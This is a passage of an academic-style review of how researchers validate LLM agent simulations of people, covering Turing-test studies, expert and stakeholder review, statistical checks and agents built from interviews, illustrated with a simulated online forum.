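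Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly, through how well behaviour fits the interrogator's idea of a human or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and the most common reasons for their judgements concerned style and the flow of conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would.

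Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a model judged human more often than real people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that if two people competed, one might well seem more human than the other, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not a person. This is a fair reply for a contest between one machine and one person, but it does not carry over to simulations. If every agent in a simulated forum fitted the popular idea of a forum member, the forum would be a caricature, with the same lack of variety that statistical comparisons have found in other simulated populations. Whoever validates a simulation should therefore treat a score well above 50 per cent as a warning, just like a score well below it.

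The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent by having the model play an introverted young person who uses slang. A simulated forum of 100 such characters might do very well in a test that compares them with real members one at a time, even though the members of a real forum are more varied.

In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators who often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. Russell and colleagues found that people who often used language models for writing were more accurate, but those judges read whole articles, whereas Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. Agents in a simulation talk to one another and seldom receive such messages, so a model's failure to handle them would be weak evidence of how it behaves on a forum.

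### From matching threads to a valid simulation

Even if a simulated thread passes every version of the test, with experienced judges and a good classifier, this doesn't show that the simulation is valid unless the test covered everything the simulation has to get right.

Bouleimen and colleagues copied the structure of each conversation and the length of each comment from real threads, so that only the wording could differ. That was sensible for an experiment about wording, but agents in a running simulation decide whether to reply, to whom and at what length. In the simulated Voat, agents got some of these choices wrong, producing threads that were too long and too many comments. Agents based on the same model could pass the Collective Turing Test and still produce a forum with these faults.

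Judges who see one pair of threads at a time can't tell that twenty simulated runs are nearly the same, or that the agents playing newcomers hold the opinions of long-standing members. A researcher could catch some of these problems by showing judges ten real threads and ten simulated ones, with a note on who each author is, and asking which set is real. This takes far more reading per judgement and needs judges who know how the forum's members behave.

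The test also needs real behaviour for comparison, and there are no threads yet in which members react to the new rule on abuse. Agents might imitate last year's threads perfectly but then accept a week's suspension more calmly than any real member would.

A simulation can be useful even if people can tell it from real behaviour. GPT-3's training data did not cover COVID-19, but SimReddit used the model to imitate a community about COVID vaccines. It generated a thread in which one user asks about the vaccine and another advises giving up vaccines altogether. A judge who knew the real community might have recognised the thread as fake, but a designer who read it would still have learned, before opening the community, that its rules needed to cover medical misinformation.

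## Expert and stakeholder judgement of a simulation

A former moderator who read the simulated forum would notice missing roles, impossible actions and reasons no member would have, which a stranger could not. The agents might include no long-standing member who calms quarrels by private message, though several real members do this every week. A suspended agent might keep sending private messages, which the forum's software blocks. Another might say it has stopped insulting people for fear of losing access to the archive, which anyone can read without an account. The threads could still get good believability ratings, because the writing is fine.

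Researchers therefore sometimes ask experts or stakeholders to judge a simulation. Experts know the setting through their work, and stakeholders are affected by what happens there. For the forum, former moderators are experts and members are stakeholders.

### A client who calms down too quickly

Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, compared how peer supporters and mental health professionals judged a simulation. They built SimClient, a GPT-4o agent that plays a distressed person seeking help by text message. Twelve trained peer supporters, who offer emotional support without a professional licence, each had a conversation with it. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of two conversations each. Both groups used the same seven-point scales.

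The peer supporters gave SimClient an average realism score of 4.8, and the professionals gave it 3.8. Their scores for the same conversations had a correlation of only 0.18. The supporter and the professional agreed on whether the conversation was natural in five of the twelve cases, fewer than expected by chance (kappa = −0.24).

The professionals' reasons are more informative than their scores. They expected a distressed client to hesitate, dwell on feelings and resist advice, but SimClient asked for help outright, took the first suggestion and cheered up within 11 minutes. In one conversation it asked the supporter how they were doing. Most of these faults are missing behaviours, which are hard to notice without having met real clients. The professionals also thought that, with these faults, SimClient would let beginners practise skills such as paraphrasing but would not prepare them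 for clients who resist.

The study can't show that the professionals were right. The peer supporters had talked to SimClient, while the professionals only reviewed the conversations, which might account for some of the difference. Each conversation also had just one professional reviewer, so we don't know whether two professionals would have agreed any better with each other. One professional found a human supporter's messages so scripted that they wondered whether the researchers had planted an AI as a test.

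*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) shows how to make expert review more rigorous. It evaluates WitnessSim, which simulates witnesses giving testimony, partly by having practising attorneys compare its output with authentic testimony without knowing which is which. It also asks a cooperative witness five increasingly accusatory leading questions, and the witness should neither refuse at once nor agree to everything. An evasive witness should dodge important questions about the case more than trivial ones. The researchers wrote the scoring rules beforehand so that a fluent answer could not change the standard. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* suggests that structured procedures like these may make experts more consistent, and warns that assertive or authoritative text can lead evaluators to overrate its quality.

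### Farmers who played the agents' parts

Modellers consulted stakeholders long before language models existed. In companion modelling, which French researchers developed in the 1990s for problems such as sharing water or land, the people whose situation a model represents help build, check and use it. *Multi-agent systems and role games* explains that the model is a companion because it helps mediate between people and changes as their discussions progress.

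*Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems* (Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty, 2001) describes irrigation schemes in the Senegal River valley that had produced disappointing results. The researchers suspected that farmers were coordinating badly, and built an agent-based model called SHADOC to explore this. The simulated farmers borrow money, share the water from one pumping station and imitate neighbours who seem to be doing well. The researchers could not expect real farmers to read the program, so they turned a simplified version into a game.

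Each player drew three cards, which set the player's social status, how intensively to farm and whether to repay debts. A blackboard in one room showed the plots, and a second room represented the villages. The players went through several seasons of borrowing, watering their rice and settling their accounts. The cards and rules corresponded to parts of the model, so a farmer who objected to a card was objecting to an assumption in the model.

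The researchers began with half-day sessions in the area they had studied. They dropped a few rules that one group of players thought unimportant. Players also made sure the board was clean before the researchers left, so that people from other villages could not see how they had behaved. They evidently thought the game was close to life. But the sessions never got past the second season, so the researchers could not test how the model developed over time.

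A three-day workshop in October 1999, with ten players from different parts of the valley, allowed a longer game. The players largely accepted how the simulated seasons unfolded but denied that caste had anything to do with irrigation. They also mostly chose to play intensive farmers who paid their debts, which real farmers don't always do. Local observers thought the players, who had never met before, were being politically correct. A presidential election was approaching, and officially the caste system did not exist.

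The players conceded that other social hierarchies affected lending and labour in the way the model assumed, so the researchers kept a general hierarchy in the game and stopped insisting on caste. This was a sensible compromise. But stakeholders know things that researchers don't and would prefer not to say some of them, so it remained unclear whether the players had corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact.

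In *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation*, Daré and Barreteau (2003) later compared the game with real negotiations over loans in one village. The players accepted the game as a simplified picture of their situation, but their real social positions influenced how they played their roles. The game is therefore a good way to learn about a village but a weaker test of the model, because the players, rather than the rules, may make a session resemble village life.

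The forum's operator could hold a similar game, in which ten members play the agents' personas for an evening and a moderator issues the new warnings. The game would probably reveal gaps in the rule, but it would be a less reliable guide to how abusive members respond, since few people would want to play an abuser convincingly in front of others.

### Checking individuals with people and totals with statistics

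In *Sociology and simulation* (*American Journal of Sociology*), Moss and Edmonds (2005) divide validation between people and statistics. Their example is a model of household water demand in which households influence one another. They check the behaviour of individual agents against accounts of how people behave, and total demand against aggregate data. Participants can supply or correct the accounts. Moss and Edmonds call this combined approach cross-validation.

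Moss and Edmonds do not rely on standard tests because many social time series show leptokurtosis and clustered volatility. Leptokurtosis means that most changes are small but extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Under a bell curve, a daily change of four standard deviations should happen about once in 43 years. Clustered volatility means that large changes tend to follow large changes, so calm and turbulent periods alternate. They found that agent-based models produce both properties when the agents are socially embedded and metastable. Such agents watch one another and keep their habits until something pushes them to change, and then several may change together.

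These properties undermine tests such as the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones by adding up

(observed − expected)² / expected

over all the categories. Suppose that the real forum had 20 stormy weeks out of 100 and the simulation implies 10. The sum is 100/10 + 100/90, or about 11.1, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, and the simulation seems to have failed. But if every quarrel lasts five weeks, the 20 stormy weeks were really four quarrels where the simulation implied two. Chance would produce at least four about one time in seven. The test treats each week as a separate piece of evidence, and clustering means that it isn't. Fat tails cause a different problem, because a single extreme week can change an estimate of the usual variation so much that the estimate never settles.

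Moss and Edmonds conclude that these properties rule out many standard techniques. This is true of tests that assume independent observations or a normal distribution, but other statistical methods assume neither, and researchers can compare whole runs or whole quarrels instead of weeks. Researchers can also use the properties to check a simulation, as in pattern-oriented modelling. If real demand has sudden clustered jumps and simulated demand is smooth, the model is missing something.

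The other half of their method is harder to apply to LLM agents, because they have no rules that anyone can read. A householder could object to a conventional agent's rule, but with an LLM agent, stakeholders can reject only its behaviour or the reasons it gives.

### Sixteen months with an emergency team

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) gives the most detailed account of expert review in an LLM agent simulation. Between May 2024 and August 2025, Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency preparedness team. Five officials took part: the directors responsible for disaster recovery, reputation and social media, and two emergency specialists. The team normally based its plans on the previous year's and on experience, and did not routinely use simulations.

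After interviewing the three directors, the researchers built a simulation of 100 students who receive a lockdown announcement and discuss it online. The team agreed that rumours were a serious problem but doubted the simulation because they had nothing to compare it with. In a real emergency, much of the talk takes place in private channels or among people overseas whom the university cannot reach. The researchers and the team then chose to simulate the evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony instead, where the team can watch the crowd.

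In early April 2025 the team watched a simulation of 500 students leaving a simplified stadium. They objected that the simulation lacked aisles, bottlenecks, volunteer coordinators, realistic numbers and the wording of real announcements. One specialist noticed that all the agents moved at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities.

By late April the simulation had 3,000 agents, coordinators, slower-moving agents and the stadium's real features. The disaster recovery director pointed out that the trouble began well before students reached the exits, when those heading for distant gates collided with one another. The team could now discuss where volunteers should stand, and it used recordings of the simulation to train them before the ceremony.

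The researchers then watched and filmed the ceremony in May. More than half of the people there were relatives or friends, whom the earlier versions of the simulation had left out. The worst crowding was near their seats, where graduates went to find them. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including families who sit apart from the graduates and try to rejoin them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose where each agent went and wrote its messages, while a conventional program moved it through the crowd. In June three of the officials judged that the simulated crowd left an ordinary ceremony much as real crowds did.

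In August the researchers used this version to compare evacuation plans for severe weather and for a bomb threat. They measured how long it took 80 per cent of the agents to leave. Moving the coordinators, one of the team's main ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23 per cent in severe weather, and also helped in a bomb threat unless the bomb was near it. One specialist proposed another exit behind the stage, but it did less well in the simulation and the team dropped the idea.

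| Simulated result | What the team or researchers compared it with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours after a lockdown announcement | Nothing, because they had no access to the real conversations | The team turned to another subject |
| Time to empty the stadium after an ordinary ceremony | The team's experience and the 2025 ceremony | About 20 minutes in both, according to one official |
| Where crowds form after an ordinary ceremony | The team's experience and recordings of the 2025 ceremony | Similar, once the simulation included families |
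| Evacuation in severe weather or a bomb threat | No real evacuation | Untested |

### What the officials' judgement was good for

Li and colleagues draw several lessons, though the evidence for them is uneven. One is that officials find a simulation useful only if they can check it against what they already know from records, observation or experience. This fits the team's decision to set aside the rumour simulation even though they cared about the subject. Li and colleagues expect simulations to work best where a situation recurs, the people using the simulation can change something, and the results concern practical matters such as staffing or waiting times. They are more doubtful about long-term climate adaptation, national security and the control of online misinformation. The forum is a better case than most, because the operator can observe ordinary weeks and change the rules.

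Trust can also grow in steps. Once the simulated crowd had left an ordinary ceremony in about 20 minutes, the officials were willing to consider what it did in a bomb threat. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap". It relies on the same "validate-then-simulate" reasoning that Hullman and colleagues criticise, and the strength of the evidence depends on which part of the model is in question. The aisles and exits are the same in an emergency, so a match on an ordinary day is some evidence about bottlenecks. It is much weaker evidence about whether frightened people obey instructions or run back for their relatives, which is the part the language model supplies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fear and authority might change behaviour in ways they had no chance to observe.

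Even on an ordinary day, a simulation can look right and still contain errors of timing and position like those that Zhao, Li and Shirado found by measuring a simulated graduation crowd against video. An official watching thousands of coloured dots would have difficulty seeing such errors.

The lesson about tacit knowledge, which people have but don't think to mention, has the best support. After seeing a version with only students, one specialist pointed out that every graduate might bring at least two relatives, and another added that families would arrange to meet at landmarks such as a goal post. Neither point had come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation should contain. An obviously incomplete simulation brought them out, so a simulation doesn't have to be accurate, or even good, to be useful in this way. Li and colleagues recommend asking experts "what's missing here?"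 instead of whether the simulation is correct. They warn that the list of missing details can grow without end, and found that criticism helped most when it bore on a decision the officials could make.

### Adopted advice and accurate predictions

The team adopted the project's proposals to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is localised, and to write different procedures for different emergencies. The third proposal, to open the northwest exit, went to a formal feasibility review. The team also committed to using the simulation in later planning and training.

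None of this, including the team's decision to train volunteers with its recordings, shows that the simulation predicts how a crowd behaves. The team began using the recordings before anyone had compared the simulation with a real ceremony, and the recorded version left out more than half of the people who would be there. The recordings may still have been good training material, since volunteers can learn from them that crowds form long before the exits.

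Adoption depended heavily on who had the authority to act. The proposal with the most striking figure, a 23 per cent saving, had to wait because it required changes to the stadium. The officials could change training and procedures themselves, but only within limits, because the local police take command in a bomb threat. Adoption is therefore better evidence about the university than about its crowds.

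The study also does not show that the simulation was necessary. The five officials met researchers regularly to discuss evacuation and might have thought of families and new exits anyway, and the study had no comparison team working without a simulation. A conventional crowd model might also have shown that another exit would help. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, and say that they did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They suggest measuring whether the training changes what coordinators do in drills, which would be a good start.

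Companion modellers had already separated a model's accuracy from its acceptance by stakeholders. Barreteau and colleagues intended their model for research, training and supporting discussion, not for prediction. For discussion, they cared most about legitimacy, meaning that the people negotiating accept the model as a fair basis for talking. Negotiators may accept an inaccurate model as fair or reject an accurate one.

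*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that people who treat an LLM agent simulation as a crystal ball can never settle whether to trust it, so designers should build simulations for exploring possibilities instead of for prediction. The officials found the missing families through this kind of exploration. Validation is still needed, however, because exploration soon produces predictions. A university that spends money on opening an exit because the simulation suggested it would save time has relied on one. If the forum's operator reads the simulated threads and realises that members need a way to appeal against a warning, the simulation has been useful even if its agents are unrealistic. But its predictions need to be accurate if the operator uses them to tell members that abuse will fall by a fifth.

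### Can experts judge a simulation they helped to build?

Critics of expert review suspect that experts approve whatever matches their expectations. This could have happened with the emergency team, because the researchers revised the simulation over several versions at the team's request and the same officials then judged the result. Their approval in June shows that the simulation had come to resemble their idea of the ceremony, but the reviews could have left a mistaken idea uncorrected.

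The officials' decisions count against the suspicion that they were simply looking for confirmation. They had expected the position of coordinators to matter, and they accepted a simulation result in which it did not. They also gave up the exit behind the stage, which one of them had proposed. But accepting a surprising result is risky when nobody has tested it, because the officials might have been right about the coordinators and the simulation wrong.

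Reviewers could write down what they expect before they see a simulation, so that researchers can tell whether they agree with it only in hindsight. Officials from another university, who took no part in the design, could also review the simulation. Researchers could include a version with a deliberate fault, such as a crowd in which nobody looks for relatives, and see whether the reviewers object, much as Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check their interrogators.

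Li and colleagues studied one team at one university, and say their close relationship with the officials may have influenced the outcome. The project also took 16 months, more time than most institutions can commit. The finding about tacit knowledge is the most likely to hold elsewhere, since Barreteau and colleagues and Sim and colleagues also learned what their models lacked by showing them to people who knew the setting. Nobody has shown that trust built on ordinary events leads to good decisions about extraordinary ones.

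The worry that people will trust a simulation too much because its output is readable is harder to answer, because Li and colleagues saw signs of this. In early versions, the agents behaved fluently and plausibly even though their simulated surroundings had little detail. The simulation therefore looked relevant to policy but its limits were not apparent, and the officials could not easily judge when to rely on it. Taking part in the design may add to the problem. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), which studied people shaping agents to represent themselves, calls participation a possible "overtrust engine". An official who sees a ramp they asked for has a reason to trust that part of the simulation, but may also come to trust other parts, such as the bomb threat.

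### Conditions for simulating a population

In the stadium project, officials reviewed the simulation of students and families. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that review by officials alone is not enough when simulations inform decisions about whole populations. Their position paper, which reports no experiment, starts from the concerns that simulations of untried policies are hard to validate and that accurate simulations can do harm. A crowd model that helps plan an evacuation could also help an attacker cause the most disruption, and a model of how immigrants respond to support could help a hostile government drive them out.

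Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions.

**Simulations of marginalised groups can't be assumed to be neutral.** Past data about these groups often record how institutions treated them. If the forum's moderators used to punish newcomers more harshly than others, the records will make newcomers look more abusive than they were, and agents that match the records will pass a statistical test while reproducing the moderators' bias. Luo and colleagues argue that such simulations should not play a significant role in policy unless the developers have checked them against the group's own reported experience, calibrated them with data the group helped to produce, and stated which differences within the group the model cannot capture.

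**Researchers should not simulate people without their participation.** Those affected should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, compare its behaviour with their own experience, and be able to contest the interpretation of the results. Asking them to comment on a finished simulation does not count as participation. Luo and colleagues support participation for ethical reasons, and also because people often know from experience when an assumption about them is false. They also fear that a simulation turns a political question, such as who should bear a cost, into a technical one that only modellers can argue about.

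Simulations should not be run without accountability. The record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and people affected by a decision need a way to challenge how the simulation was used in it. Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish and update reports with this information.

The stadium project only partly meets these conditions. The officials who would use the simulation helped to design it, but Li and colleagues, who built it, also organised its validation. The final version included 44 agents representing students with accessibility needs, a subject an official had raised. Disabled students could have said whether these agents took the same routes and waited for the same help as they would. This would have been a small addition to the project.

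The conditions would be hard for small exploratory studies to meet, and Luo and colleagues aim them at simulations that inform consequential decisions. A more serious problem is their rule that any divergence between the model's output and a community's own reports is a failure of the model. In Senegal, the players denied that caste mattered and presented themselves as people who paid their debts. Under this rule, the researchers would have to count the model's bad payers as an error, though real farmers did sometimes default. A disagreement between a model and the people it represents is a reason to investigate both, preferably with evidence of what people did.

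Members of a community also disagree with each other. On the forum, members who have suffered abuse and members who have received warnings would probably describe the same quarrels differently, and a simulation that satisfied one group could seem like a caricature to the other. The operator would learn more by recording each group's objections separately than by asking the forum for a single judgement.

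## Asking people to judge agents built to represent them

When an agent represents a particular member of the forum, that member can check it in two ways. She can answer the same questions without seeing the agent's answers, which gives the researcher reference data. She can also read what the agent wrote and judge whether it represents her. These checks are not interchangeable, even though she knows herself better than anyone else does. People sometimes approve of agents that answer differently from them, and an agent can match most of a person's answers with almost no information about that person.

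### A thousand people and their agents

The largest set of interviews used for this purpose comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make each agent, the researchers put a participant's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

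The second session is there because people do not always give the same answer twice. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the agent matches / share that the person repeats

If a member repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later and her agent matches 68 per cent of them, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent. The study's first version, published in 2024 and using GPT-4o, gave 85 per cent as its headline figure for the GSS. The 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the unadjusted figures, so readers can see what is lost in the 85 per cent.

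| Source of the GSS answers | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered from the commonest answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Agents given demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Agents given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Agents given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
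| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would get a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent. The interview therefore added about 12 points, which closed about half the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. This is a real achievement, but a score of 87 per cent makes it look larger than it is.

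Dividing by consistency also favours agents of inconsistent people. If one member repeats 60 per cent of her answers and her agent matches 54 per cent, the agent scores 90 per cent. If another repeats 95 per cent and his agent matches 76 per cent, that agent scores 80 per cent, although it is right much more often. An agent can even match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten, independently each time, will repeat an answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always says yes will match 90 per cent, for a normalised accuracy of about 110 per cent.

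Park and colleagues report that an interview transcript contains the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gives a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of a transcript is redundant, since agents given only a random fifth of it still matched 67.1 per cent of answers.

### Telling one person from another

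In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested agents on less familiar questions. They built the agents from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited those people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between person and agent, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent answers 6, the gap is a sixth of the range and the score is 0.83.

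The agents scored 0.748 on average. Random answers scored 0.629, a language model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and one that knew only demographic details scored 0.746. Giving the agents hundreds of personal answers therefore barely improved accuracy over demographic details alone.

Personal details did help the agents to rank people. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers for each question. It averaged 0.20 for the full agents, 0.15 with demographic details alone and 0.08 with no personal information. These correlations are weak, and much lower than those in the first version of the 1,000-person study. Part of the reason is that the earlier study calculated the correlation across questions for each participant. Suppose that nearly every forum member supports a ban on spam and opposes a membership fee. An agent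 that does the same will match almost any member's answers closely across the two questions, even if it contains no information about that member. A forum operator who wants to predict which members will leave needs the correlation across members.

Peng and colleagues also objected that outsiders could not check how far the interviews in the 1,000-person study overlapped with the test questions. The 2026 version of the study partly meets this objection, because its researchers compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. The transcripts remain private, for good reason. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

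The two studies' findings still differ on whether personal information overrides a model's default tendencies. Peng and colleagues found that their agents' answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. In the 2026 version of the 1,000-person study, agents with both interview and survey data matched the person they represented 73 per cent of the time and the generic model 64 per cent. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The questions probably matter too, because predicting someone's GSS answers from their other GSS answers is easier than predicting their answers in a new study about hiring algorithms.

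The interviews did not help the agents predict people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between people's choices and their agents' was 0.29 with interview and survey data and 0.27 with demographic details. Predicting that everyone would choose the average gave a gap of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. This is discouraging for the forum, because a member's response to a warning is arguably more like a choice in a game than an opinion in a survey.

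Even agents that are accurate about individuals can be wrong about the forum. Suppose each of 100 members has a 70 per cent chance of approving the new rule, and nothing in the interviews shows who will approve. The most accurate prediction for every member is "approves". Each agent has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but the simulated forum is unanimous. Park and colleagues accept that individual accuracy does not guarantee an accurate simulation of the population. Their best prompted agents still varied less than people, and exaggerated the effects of the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

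### Right about the group and wrong about the person

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found the opposite pattern. They recorded 51 people who work with documents every day answering interview questions about their work, such as how they read long files and what they thought of AI tools. The agents ran on GPT-4o and largely followed the Smallville design, with the interview transcripts as their memory.

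The participants and their agents judged four proposed AI tools, including one that turned documents into interactive audio. They rated each tool's usefulness, its ease of use and their intention to use it from 1 to 7, and how likely they were to recommend it from 0 to 10. They also commented in their own words. Three days later, the participants repeated the whole task.

| Compared with people's first answers | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance, 1-to-7 ratings | Wasserstein distance, 0-to-10 ratings |
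|---|---|---|---|
| The same people three days later | 44.6% | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Agents with interviews | 30.0% | 0.227 | 0.487 |
| Agents with basic details such as job title | 25.9% | 0.393 | 0.513 |
| Agents with no information | 25.6% | 1.058 | 1.678 |

Wang and Siu call the interview agents "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". "Distribution-calibrated" refers to the distances on the 1-to-7 ratings, where the agents' answers as a group were almost as close to people's first answers as people's second answers were. These distances ignore who gave which answer, so they are no evidence that any agent resembles its own person. "Identity-imprecise" refers to the exact matches, on which the interview agents reached 67 per cent of people's own consistency. Agents with no information reached 57 per cent, and the differences between the kinds of agent were not significant.

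"Distribution-calibrated" is also generous for the 0-to-10 ratings, where the distance was more than twice the human distance and barely smaller than with basic details alone. Wang and Siu suggest using such agents to find the most promising of several ideas. This requires the agents to rank the ideas as people would, and distances calculated over all four tools together cannot show whether they do.

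A fault that matters more for the forum is that only one agent rejected the audio tool outright, compared with about 30 per cent of the participants. Wang and Siu found the same main themes in the comments of both groups, such as listening while commuting and worries about accuracy and privacy. But one participant objected that the tool was only for phones when most of his work was on a computer, and another said that he needed to read things himself. The agents' criticisms nearly always implied that they would use the tool if it were improved. A forum simulated this way would contain many members with suggestions about the moderation rule and hardly any who would leave because of it.

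### Agents that people helped to write

These studies all used people's answers as reference data and did not ask whether people felt that the agents represented them. Fell asked this in his study of co-designed agents, which led him to describe participation as a possible "overtrust engine". Twelve people living in the United Kingdom each helped to build an agent to represent their preferences about household energy.

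Participants first completed a survey about their values, personality and home. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a written description, which the participant corrected in an online interview. Participants then answered three energy questions, read their agent's answers to the same questions, and said what was wrong with them. If an answer was far off, the program rewrote the description and the agent tried again. Afterwards, participants answered survey questions about five new scenarios, and Fell had the agents answer the same questions separately.

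Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, however, agreement between each participant and their agent ranged from complete to almost none. The agents did best where participants mostly agreed with one another, which is where a personal description is least necessary. The agents never chose the neutral option, although some participants did. One scenario concerned slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power is available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the participant was against, often because they might need the car urgently.

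Participants sometimes shifted their opinions towards their agents', and several said that the agent's answer was better than their own. One wanted cheaper energy for poor households to depend on the time of day, partly so that people would not watch television all day. The agent said that such households might find it hard to change their routines, and the participant then said that it had captured everything they would want. The agent would have seemed accurate if the researcher had recorded only this verdict, but the participant had given a different opinion a moment earlier.

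Fell suggests several reasons for the approval. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as specific to them, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. They also value things they helped to make, and may prefer a considerate answer to their own. Participants could not see that the agents were too much alike, because each saw only one.

### How firmly the study supports its warning

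The study shows that approval and accuracy can diverge. It does not show that participation caused the approval, because it had no comparison group that received finished agents without helping to write them. Most participants also liked the idea of being represented by an agent before they began. There were only twelve participants, so Fell did no statistical tests and does not present the numbers as estimates for anyone else.

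The participants' judgment was also more reasonable than the word "overtrust" implies. They never saw their agents' answers to the new scenarios. The answers they had seen were either close to their own from the start or came from an agent they could correct, so they had good reason to say the agent had done well. Their mistake, if they made one, was to assume that it would do equally well on other questions.

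Some of the disagreement may also be due to the participants. Most had no settled views on car charging or energy tariffs. Park and colleagues and Wang and Siu asked their participants the same questions twice, but Fell did not, so we don't know how often his participants would have changed their answers. Such changes could explain many of the individual mismatches, but not why the agents were so similar or why they leaned in one direction on car charging. Fell makes this point and treats the "overtrust engine" as a proposed mechanism.

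A larger study could directly test whether helping to write an agent causes people to overtrust it. Researchers could randomly assign people either to help write their agents or to receive finished ones, then ask everyone to predict how many of their agent's answers to new questions would match their own. Overtrust would be the predicted number minus the actual number. If participation causes overtrust, it should be larger among those who helped.

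On the forum, the researcher could show each member two replies to a warning, one from their own agent and one from another member's, without saying which is which. If members choose their own agent's reply only half the time, their approval of it means little, because another member's agent suits them just as well. Members should also write their own answers before they see any agent's, so that the agent's answer cannot influence theirs.

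People's judgements of agents built to represent them are more useful for finding faults than for scoring accuracy. Fell's participants toned down agent descriptions that were too kind and added facts that no survey had asked about, such as health conditions that made it dangerous to turn down the heating. One participant objected to cheaper energy tariffs for poor households, but the agents kept supporting these tariffs until the descriptions ruled that out.

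A member may reject an accurate agent. She might insist that she would never answer a warning with an insult, when the forum's records show that she has done so twice. The records are better evidence of what she will do next time than her denial is. But if the operator also uses the agent to find out whether she accepts the rule, the agent is speaking for her, and she has a claim to be heard even if she predicts her own behaviour badly.

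### Being simulated and being heard

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim central to its case against replacing human participants. The paper reviews 16 proposals to do so (13 papers and three commercial products). Fourteen promised greater speed or scale, eight promised lower costs, and eight promised more diverse data, for example by simulating women or ethnic minorities.

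Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome many practical faults, such as invented facts and poor imitation of minority opinions, but their main argument would apply even to a perfect imitation. People who take part in a decision can refuse to answer, object to the question, withdraw, or complain to a newspaper. When an agent takes their place, they lose these powers and the developer gains control. Simulating a group that researchers have long excluded may make a project look inclusive while the group's members still have no say.

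Suppose that the operator builds a perfectly accurate agent for every member and finds that 60 per cent accept the new rule. The figure is correct, but it would be false to announce that the forum has been consulted, because no member has had a chance to argue, propose a different rule or organise opposition. This objection is about who gets to decide rather than how well the simulation predicts. It is therefore a weak objection to using agents only to estimate how much abuse will fall, but a much stronger one to using them to claim that members agree.

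Agents would probably add little from members who don't reply to consultations. A good agent needs an interview, and members who ignore surveys are unlikely to sit for one. Without it, their agents would have to rely on demographic details, which in the 1,000-person study did hardly better than always predicting the most common answer. This weakens the argument an operator might make that ordinary consultations are hardly inclusive either, since the same few members always reply, and that agents could add the views of the rest.

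The more common reply is that agents can supplement consultation without replacing it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) concludes that language models can complement human participants but not replace them, and Wang and Siu say the same about product research. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, expects that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but says the point of polling is to ask real people. Agnew and colleagues also do not rule out AI that supports participation. For instance, the operator could use agents to find the three most provocative of twenty draft warnings and then discuss those with members.

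People can also keep some control over their agents. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Park argues that an agent should belong to the person it portrays, as genetic data should. His team keeps a log where participants can see how others use their agents. Most of Fell's participants were willing to let researchers, companies and government use theirs if they were told about each use and could opt out. But Fell notes that an agent based on a person can stop being under that person's direction. If a member changes her mind about the rule after a quarrel in September, her agent will still reflect the views she held in June.

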